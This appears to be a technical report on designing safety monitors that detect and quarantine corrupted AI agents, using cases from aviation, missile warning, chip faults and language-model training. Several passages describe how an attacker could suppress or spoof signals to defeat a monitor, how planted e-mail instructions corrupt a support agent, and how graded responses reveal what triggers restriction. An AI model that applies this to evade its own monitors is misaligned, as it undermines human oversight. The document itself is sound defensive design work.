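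That risk is acceptable because MCAS is meant to make the control column feel as heavy as regulations require in unusual maneuvers, and the FAA found that the aircraft's basic stall behavior met the rules with or without it. A false activation, by contrast, could be fatal. Requiring agreement suits an automatic action whose absence does little harm, but an operator whose monitor has to stop a spreading compromise can't rely on the same argument.

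Boeing also limited the harm from a false activation. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. Every 737 MAX now also displays a warning to the pilots when the sensors disagree. Before the crashes, this warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. A safety monitor could similarly alert staff when signals that usually agree stop agreeing, since one of them may have failed.

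### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

US missile warning uses two kinds of sensor that depend on different physics, an approach the military calls "dual phenomenology". According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to a Senate committee (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Natural heat sources can look like a launch to a satellite but shouldn't produce a missile track on radar. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, but a falling rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

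From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate sensor readings and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four events led to a higher-level conference to assess the threat, but none reached the final stage, which would have included the President.

Two of those four events came from false data that entered the system downstream of the sensors. In November 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated data into the warning computers. On June 3, 1980, a display at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip in the communications equipment was replacing zeros with twos in messages about the number of missiles.

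Officers rejected the June warning within minutes because direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed no launches, and different command posts were displaying different numbers. If the direct feeds had passed through the same faulty equipment, having two kinds of sensor might not have helped. Signals need separate paths to the monitor as well as separate sources of evidence.

In a memoir passage reproduced by the National Security Archive, the former intelligence official Robert Gates describes a false alarm that nearly reached the President. An aide told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 missiles were on their way. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the President, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes that someone had loaded by mistake.

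The main risk of requiring confirmation is delay. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine can take less. Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts, which could remove the second source of evidence before it had confirmed the first.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US military instruction that makes different trade-offs for different threats. For attacks on North America, the instruction rates warning coverage by how well both infrared and radar sensors cover the areas from which missiles might come. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, it prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports, because those missiles arrive so soon. The procedures may have changed since 2011, but operators of safety monitors can apply the same principle by requiring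 confirmation for slow threats and acting on one signal for fast ones.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers could have recognized a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They didn't answer the question, but it matters for any monitor that an attacker might try to discredit with false alarms.

### Deliberate interference

Equipment usually fails without regard to which signals matter most, but an attacker can choose which ones to target. An attacker can defeat an all-signals rule by keeping one signal quiet. Under an any-signal rule, an attacker who can make one signal fire can get a healthy agent quarantined, perhaps to disrupt the company's service. Under the two-of-three rule, an attacker must influence two signals to either prevent a quarantine or cause a false one.

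Requiring several signals may protect less than their number suggests, because an attacker may be able to influence several of them with one kind of access. Suppose two of three signals are based on text that the support agent writes. An attacker who controls the agent's writing could influence both, and so defeat a two-of-three rule with that access alone. Designers should therefore count the separate kinds of access an attacker would need.

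Signals that the component can't influence are the strongest defense, such as the payment records mentioned earlier if the agent has no permission to edit them. Under a mixed rule, a mismatch between those records and the agent's claims could trigger quarantine by itself, so the attacker couldn't prevent it by suppressing the other signals.

Interference can also make a missing reading evidence of corruption, because readings may then go missing more often for corrupted agents than for healthy ones. Suppose the message classifier's readings go missing for 1% of healthy agents and 10% of corrupted ones. A missing reading then multiplies the odds of corruption by 10. If the other two signals have fired, it raises the probability of corruption from 24% to 76%. Staff should first check whether readings are also missing for other agents, since a crashed log collector would affect many agents at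 once and be weak evidence about any one of them.

Operators need a way to switch off broken signals, but the same switch could also turn off working ones. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a South Texas reactor design that prevents software from operating the switch. Each of the four divisions of the shutdown system has its own key-operated switches for bypassing sensors and trip logic. Similarly, a monitor's operator could deny monitored agents permission to change the monitor's settings.

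### Reputation scores for dishonest signals

Kallas studies how a central unit can combine reports when some sensors are dishonest. Engineers call such sensors Byzantine, after a problem posed by Leslie Lamport and colleagues in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Dishonest reports can cause false alarms or missed detections. In shared radio networks, for example, devices report whether the licensed user of a frequency is transmitting. A dishonest device can keep the frequency for itself by falsely reporting that it is busy, or lead other devices to interfere with the licensed user by falsely reporting that it is free.

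One defense gives each sensor a reputation score. In each round, the central unit makes a provisional decision by majority vote and counts which sensors agree with it. It then excludes sensors whose scores are too low. Suppose five sensors each observe correctly 90% of the time, but one always reports the opposite of what it observes. Over 20 rounds, each of the other four agrees with the majority about 18 times on average, and the inverted one about 3 times. Excluding the inverted sensor reduces the majority's error rate from 4.7% to 2.8%, if a coin toss settles ties among the remaining four.

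The exclusion threshold poses the same dilemma as a quarantine threshold, because making it strict enough to remove more dishonest sensors also removes more honest ones. Kallas therefore develops a softer scheme with graded reputation scores. Kallas also models the problem as a game in which attackers adapt to the rule and the designer chooses it with their likely responses in mind. This analysis tests a rule better than its performance against past attacks does, since attackers may change their methods once they know the rule.

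Reputation scores work less well for safety monitors, because corruption is rare and most provisional decisions are "healthy". In the support-agent example, suppose the message classifier is broken and never fires, and the monitor uses the two-of-three rule. On healthy agents, the classifier's output differs from the decision only when both other signals fire, which happens in 0.25% of checks. Each working signal differs from the decision whenever it fires alone, which happens in 4.75% of checks. The broken signal would therefore get the highest reputation score of the three.

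Like the adaptive weighting described earlier, reputation scores also penalize a signal that is the only one to detect some corruption. An operator can avoid both problems by scoring signals on test cases whose true state is known, including many corrupted ones. A signal that never fires would then lose points for missing every corrupted case, and a signal that alone detects one kind of corruption would gain points for detecting it.

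## What to do before the evidence is complete

The rules so far either leave an agent alone or quarantine it, and much of the trade-off between false alarms and misses comes from having only these two options. When two of the support agent's three signals fire, the probability of corruption is 3.3%. That is too high to ignore, but about 29 in 30 such agents are healthy. An operator could instead run another test or remove some of the agent's permissions, which does little harm if the agent turns out to be healthy.

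### A threshold for each response

The possible responses form a ladder: log the readings, test further, restrict the agent, quarantine it, remove it. Each step costs more if the agent is healthy and prevents more harm if it is corrupted. The cost-based threshold for quarantine extends to every step. Moving up one step is worthwhile when:

odds of corruption > (added cost if the agent is healthy) / (extra harm prevented if it is corrupted)

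Suppose, for illustration, that a false quarantine does 1 unit of harm and a missed corruption does 100. A program tests an agent by comparing its recent refunds with the payment records. It finds a mismatch for 40% of corrupted agents and 0.1% of healthy ones, and the monitor quarantines any agent with a mismatch. A restricted agent can still answer customers, but a person must approve its refunds and large record searches.

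| Response | Cost if healthy | Harm if corrupted | Worthwhile above this probability of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 | 100 | always |
| Test further | 0.005 | 60 | 0.0125% |
| Restrict | 0.1 | 20 | 0.24% |
| Quarantine | 1 | 0 | 4.3% |

With these thresholds, the number of firing signals determines the response. The next table applies them to the usual 100,000 checks.

| Signals firing | Probability of corruption | Response | Healthy cases | Corrupted cases |
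|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | Log | 85,652 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.02% | Test further | 13,524 | 2.7 |
| Two | 3.3% | Restrict | 712 | 24 |
| Three | 85% | Quarantine | 12 | 73 |

The total loss is about 810, compared with 1,004 for the two-of-three rule, the best counting rule when a miss counts as 100. False quarantines drop from 724 to fewer than 30, about half of which come from the test. The total loss falls much less because the 24 corrupted agents that the monitor only restricts still do some harm. If restriction stopped 95% of the harm instead of 80%, the total would be about 445. If it stopped only 60%, the operator should skip restriction and quarantine on two signals.

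Removal means deleting the agent's memory and rebuilding it from a clean copy, which can't be undone. A quarantined agent does no harm, so removing it before anyone has examined it has almost no benefit. After the examination, the choice is between removing the agent and putting it back to work. If discarding a healthy agent is as bad as 20 false quarantines and restoring a corrupted one is as bad as 100, removal is the better choice when the probability of corruption is above 17%. An examiner who still sees a one-in-five chance of corruption should therefore remove the agent.

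Suppose an agent's record signal fires at 9:05 and the other two don't. The monitor compares the agent's refunds with the payment records and finds nothing wrong. This is only weak reassurance, because the comparison misses 60% of corrupted agents. But the probability of corruption is only about 0.01%, so the agent keeps its permissions. At 9:40 the tool-call signal fires too. This raises the probability to about 2%, even after allowing for the clean comparison, and the monitor restricts the agent.

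At 9:50 the monitor repeats the comparison on the refunds made since 9:05 and finds one that no customer requested. A corrupted agent is 400 times as likely as a healthy one to produce such a mismatch, so the probability that the agent is corrupted rises to 89% and the monitor quarantines it. An examiner then finds planted instructions in an e-mail, deletes the agent's memory and restarts it from a clean copy. If the examiner had instead found a billing error that explained the refund, the agent could have gone back to work with its memory intact.

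### How Google isolates unreliable processor cores

Google isolates suspect hardware before looking for proof that it is faulty. A modern processor contains many cores, each of which runs programs separately. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes cores that pass the manufacturer's tests but sometimes compute wrong results without any error message. The paper reports a few of these "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines.

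One such core made consistent mistakes when it encrypted data. It could decrypt its own output correctly, but decrypting that output on other cores produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted data on the same core would have missed the fault, because it affected both steps.

Hochschild and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off. Missing a bad core, or finding it late, leads to failures and corrupted data. Isolating a good core wastes it. Testing takes computing time and engineers' time, so an operator can't avoid the other two problems simply by testing everything thoroughly.

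Google's engineers built a service that lets applications report suspect cores. If the reports are spread evenly over many cores, the likely cause is a software bug. If reports from several applications concentrate on a few cores, there are grounds for quarantining those cores, which engineers then test more carefully. Reports from different applications are partly independent evidence, because a bug in one application would not usually cause trouble in the others on the same core.

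Closer testing confirmed about half of the cores that people had identified as suspects. The rest were a mixture of good cores and bad cores whose faults the engineers could not reproduce, so the true share of bad cores was probably more than half. Even at one half, isolating a suspect is worthwhile if leaving a bad core running is at least as harmful as losing a good one. That condition is easy to meet, because a core is a small part of a large fleet and a bad one can damage data permanently. However, isolating a core may mean losing the whole machine. A scheduler can easily take a machine out of service, but removing a single core is harder because schedulers assume that machines of the same type have the same resources.

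Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) give a later account of the problem at Google in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million can silently produce wrong results.

One of Google's rules for finding them requires several signs together. It looks for crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system, and flags a core if all of these hold within 30 days:

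- The machine had at least five kernel crashes.
- At least 80% of them happened on the same core.
- They happened in at least three different functions of the kernel.

If five crashes fell at random on a processor with 64 cores, at least four would hit the same core only about once in 53,000 times. A bug in software that always runs on one core could also concentrate crashes there, but it would usually crash in the same function each time. Requiring crashes in three different functions rules out this explanation, whereas requiring more crashes would not.

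The rule triggers extensive testing rather than permanent removal. More than 70% of the flagged cores silently computed wrong results, and fewer than 10% were false alarms. The tests left the others as "maybe", which only a person could resolve. These figures don't show that diagnosis has improved since 2021, when one half were confirmed, because they describe cores that an automatic rule selected. A core that returns wrong answers without crashing the kernel can never meet the rule's conditions, so Google needs other checks for such cores.

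Proof is hard to get because bad chips often give correct outputs. In tests of processors already known to be bad, the median rate was one wrong output in about 1,200 hours of checking, or 50 days. At that rate, a full day of testing would expose a bad chip only about 2% of the time. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, choosing the ones most likely to be informative. The makers still found no fault in 36% of those. Mitra and colleagues say that conclusive proof can take experts several months, so Google replaces most bad chips without a full diagnosis. This is the removal decision described above, made while some doubt remains because replacing a chip costs less than proving it is bad.

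### Correcting single errors and counting repeated ones

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) presents SProbe, a program that checks a language model's matrix multiplications. Suppose a graphics processor has multiplied matrices A and B and returned C. SProbe picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again, and the two results almost always differ if C contains an error. With three comparisons, the probability of missing an error is below 1 in 2¹⁴¹.

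When the comparison fails, SProbe can either locate and repair the wrong numbers or repeat the multiplication. Repeating was faster in every configuration that Napolean and colleagues measured. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, checking and repeating took 13 milliseconds, while locating and repairing took 58. Locating the error is still useful for recording which device failed and how.

They recommend comparing each device's fault rate with that of the whole fleet, and quarantining a device after repeated events rather than a single one. They did not test this advice, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a healthy processor averages one random fault a year and a deteriorating one averages a fault a week. In a given month, 8% of healthy processors and 99% of deteriorating ones have at least one fault, a ratio of about 12. Only 0.009% of healthy processors have at least three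 faults, compared with 81% of deteriorating ones, a ratio of about 9,000.

Waiting for three faults would be dangerous if each one corrupted the model's output. SProbe corrects every error when it happens by repeating one multiplication, so the operator can wait for strong evidence before quarantining the device.

Comparing a device with the rest of the fleet also guards against bugs in the checking software, because such bugs would raise fault counts on many devices at once. While building SProbe, its developers found a bug that made their error-locating code use stale data whenever a new matrix reused an old one's memory. Repeating the check on one device would not have distinguished such a bug from bad hardware.

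The check can add substantial computing time. It took 49% as long as the multiplication for matrices of 16,384 rows and 11% as long for matrices of 65,536 rows. In a small test with a medical language model, SProbe repaired all 30 injected faults but reduced the model's speed by 30%.

### Why a cheap response allows an any-signal rule

Acting on any single warning signal raises many false alarms, but they matter much less if each takes only a few seconds of computing to handle. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to protect language model training from the silent processor faults that Altenbernd and colleagues studied. If either of two checks fires, the system discards the new gradients and repeats the training step before updating the model.

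One check recomputes the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each word draws on others, and raises an alarm if the two results differ at all. The other measures how much the signal passing through the model grows at selected layers, and compares each of six processors with the median of the rest. It raises an alarm only if one processor's deviation is unusually large and at least 1.5 times the next largest, because a transient fault affects one processor, while a harmless change in the training may affect several.

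The two checks cover different faults. Errors in the queries and keys do lasting damage but barely change the size of the signal further on, so the growth check tends to miss them. Errors elsewhere don't affect the recomputed queries and keys. A rule that required all the signals would therefore have caught very little.

Xia and colleagues injected faults into two models while training them from scratch. The detection rates below cover faults in the forward pass.

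| Model | False alarms on fault-free steps | Faults detected, 10 wrong numbers | Faults detected, 100,000 wrong numbers | Faults detected, all sizes | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1 in 814 | 43% | 86% | 71.2% | 1.65% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 in 814 | 41% | 78% | 62.9% | 6.76% |

Together, the two models had one false alarm in 1,628 steps, a rate of 0.061%. The developers of Google's Gemini estimated that silent faults could affect their training every one to two weeks. If a step took ten seconds, a week of training would contain about 60,000 steps and 37 false alarms, against at most one real fault. Because around 98% of alarms would be false, a single alarm would be poor grounds for quarantining a processor, but repeating the step after each false alarm would take only about six minutes a week. A larger system might have more false alarms because it has more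 processors to compare, and a single alarm would make all of them repeat the step.

Even responses that take little time can slow training considerably if false alarms are frequent. At the most sensitive setting, the growth check caught all 96 faults in a trial on the Llama model, including small ones, only 35% of which it caught otherwise. But it also raised false alarms on 16.5% of healthy steps, which would have lengthened training by roughly a sixth. The researchers chose a less sensitive setting that produced no false alarms in the trial. The missed faults seem to have done little harm, since the protected models ended training with almost the same prediction error as fault-free ones. A separate measure that makes errors in the gradients less damaging was partly responsible.

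Repeating a step works because these faults are transient. A permanently defective processor could repeat its mistake, and both copies of the queries and keys might then match even though they are wrong. An operator should therefore also count alarms per processor and test any processor that accumulates too many.

### Cascades of cheap and expensive checks

A cascade applies a cheap check to every case and a more expensive one only to the cases that the cheap check flags. The monitor quarantines an agent if both checks flag it, so the cascade is an all-signals rule carried out in sequence. As before, the two checks' rates multiply, with the expensive check's rates measured on the cases that reach it. The advantage of the sequence is that few cases need the expensive check:

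average cost = cost of cheap check + share escalated × cost of expensive check

The cascade can't detect more corrupted agents than its first check does, because the second check never examines the cases the first one misses. Suppose the second check takes 100 times as many resources to run as the first, detects 95% of corrupted agents and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose also that the first check is the message classifier from the beginning of the report, considered at two of its thresholds, and that the two checks are conditionally independent.

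| Arrangement | Cases escalated | Corrupted agents caught | False quarantines | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check with 5% false alarms | 5,085 | 86 | 50 | 608,500 |
| Cheap check with 20% false alarms | 20,078 | 93 | 200 | 2.1 million |
| Expensive check on every case | none | 95 | 999 | 10 million |

With the stricter threshold on the first check, even a perfect second check could catch only 90 of the 100 corrupted agents. With the looser threshold, it could catch up to 98. A false alarm from the first check leads only to one more check, so its threshold should usually be much looser than one that leads directly to quarantine. These figures would be too favorable if the two checks made the same mistakes, as the probe and the text classifier may have done when both read the same conversation.

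Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that screens a language model's conversations for dangerous requests. Lightweight classifiers read all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The full system, which also uses probes of the model's internal activity, refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the compute of the paper's baseline classifier. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so refusals of harmless requests made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) also reports that pairing a lightweight probe with a prompted language model gives the best accuracy at low compute.

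Operators can easily overlook the corrupted agents that a cascade misses. At the stricter threshold, 10 of the 94,915 unflagged cases are corrupted agents. If staff sent a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases to the second check, they would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a corrupted agent. They would learn more by planting known attacks and counting how many the first check flags.

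Checks run in sequence can also work as an any-signal rule if each one examines the cases that earlier checks passed. Mitra and colleagues report that Google found defective machines of one type this way.

| Check | Share of defective machines found | Found per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during idle time or repairs | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
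| Checks built into important applications | 10% | 393 |

The early tests miss most defective machines, but later checks can still find them. However, false alarms from all the checks add up, and the later checks are more disruptive. Tests in idle time, for example, cause no visible interruption, whereas more thorough tests require engineers to move all work off the machine. A well-designed monitor can let any one of several checks start an investigation, but require the investigation to confirm the suspicion before anyone removes the component.

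### Separating suspicion from quarantine

Software agents need a way to tell one another when one of them is under suspicion. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, a draft format for reporting the state of AI agents to a central server. One part of an agent's state, called governance, can be normal, sandboxed (working with reduced permissions), quarantined, under review, or in violation of policy.

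In the proposed sequence, a monitoring agent that suspects an attack sets the suspected agent's state to "under review" and gives a short reason. A coordinator compares the alert with those of other monitors and with the agent's recent condition, and may question the agent directly. The coordinator then quarantines the agent, sandboxes it or returns it to normal. The suspected agent can't change its own state back, and a monitor can't overrule the coordinator. The server records who made each change, which helps an examiner reconstruct what happened.

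This separates detecting a problem from deciding what to do about it, but the draft defines "under review" as suspension pending review, so a single alert stops the agent's work. Suspending the support agent on any one signal would stop about 14,000 healthy cases in 100,000. Noisy signals need a milder step before suspension, such as a log entry or sandboxing. The draft allows custom states, so an operator could add one for agents that are under suspicion but still working.

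The draft also recommends that if a monitoring agent stops responding, the coordinator should consider sandboxing the agents it was watching until monitoring resumes. This makes sense when a crash is the likely cause but an attack is possible. Gosmar and colleagues present the protocol as a proposal for discussion and have not tested it, so it is unknown how often sandboxing would interrupt healthy agents.

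An operator also needs a way to ease restrictions after imposing them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. It used those failures to build new tests and improve the model's training. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility into and control over what the model was doing. OpenAI restored access only after making these changes, and again limited it.

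Two features of this case apply to smaller monitors. OpenAI restored access after it had changed the model and the controls around it. This matters because an agent released from quarantine unchanged is as dangerous as before. OpenAI also kept the restored access limited, so it could watch for further failures before more people depended on the model. A support agent could likewise return with approval still required for refunds, and regain its other permissions after a period of normal work.

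### Costs that remain

Provisional restrictions also do harm, which the example sets at a tenth of the harm of quarantining an agent. If customers had to wait hours for someone to approve each refund, the harm might be half that of quarantine, and the operator would do better to quarantine on two signals and skip restriction. Operators may also apply restrictions too freely because each one does little harm. Restricting every agent on which at least one signal fires would affect 14,248 healthy cases and do as much harm as about 1,400 false quarantines.

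The ladder may not reduce reviewers' work. The two-of-three rule sends them 821 quarantined cases. The ladder quarantines only 85 of those and restricts the other 736, but someone may still have to review all 821. Reviewing the 13,527 cases with one firing signal would add more than 2,200 hours of work at ten minutes each, so the test at that step has to be automatic.

Tired reviewers will leave some cases unexamined, and the operator must decide what happens to those agents. If reviewers skipped 28% of the restricted cases, as security teams in the survey mentioned earlier did with their alerts, about 200 healthy agents and 7 corrupted ones would be left waiting. Corrupted agents would regain their permissions if restrictions expired automatically, but without expiry the healthy ones would stay restricted indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to lift a restriction automatically only after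 the agent has passed further tests and its signals have returned to normal, though people would still need to check for corruption that the tests can't detect.

An attacker can also learn from graded responses which actions lead to a restriction, and avoid them next time. Quarantine reveals this too, but it ends the attacker's access to that agent. An operator can reduce the problem with restrictions that are hard to notice, such as a delay before refunds take effect.

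The most serious objection is that some harm happens before any review. Once the support agent has sent customer records to an attacker, no later step on the ladder can recover them. At Google, a defective core may corrupt data for weeks before it causes five crashes. Mitra and colleagues warn that damage to security keys can make other data inaccessible. After confirming that a core is bad, engineers also have to find and recheck its earlier results.

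The timing of a check can therefore matter more than its place on the ladder. TrainSDC checks each training step before that step updates the model, and SProbe holds back the result of a multiplication until the check is complete, so both can discard an error before it does harm. The support agent's operator could likewise hold every bulk export of customer records, which can't be undone, until a check is complete, even when no signal has fired. This would also delay bulk exports by healthy agents, but not their other work.
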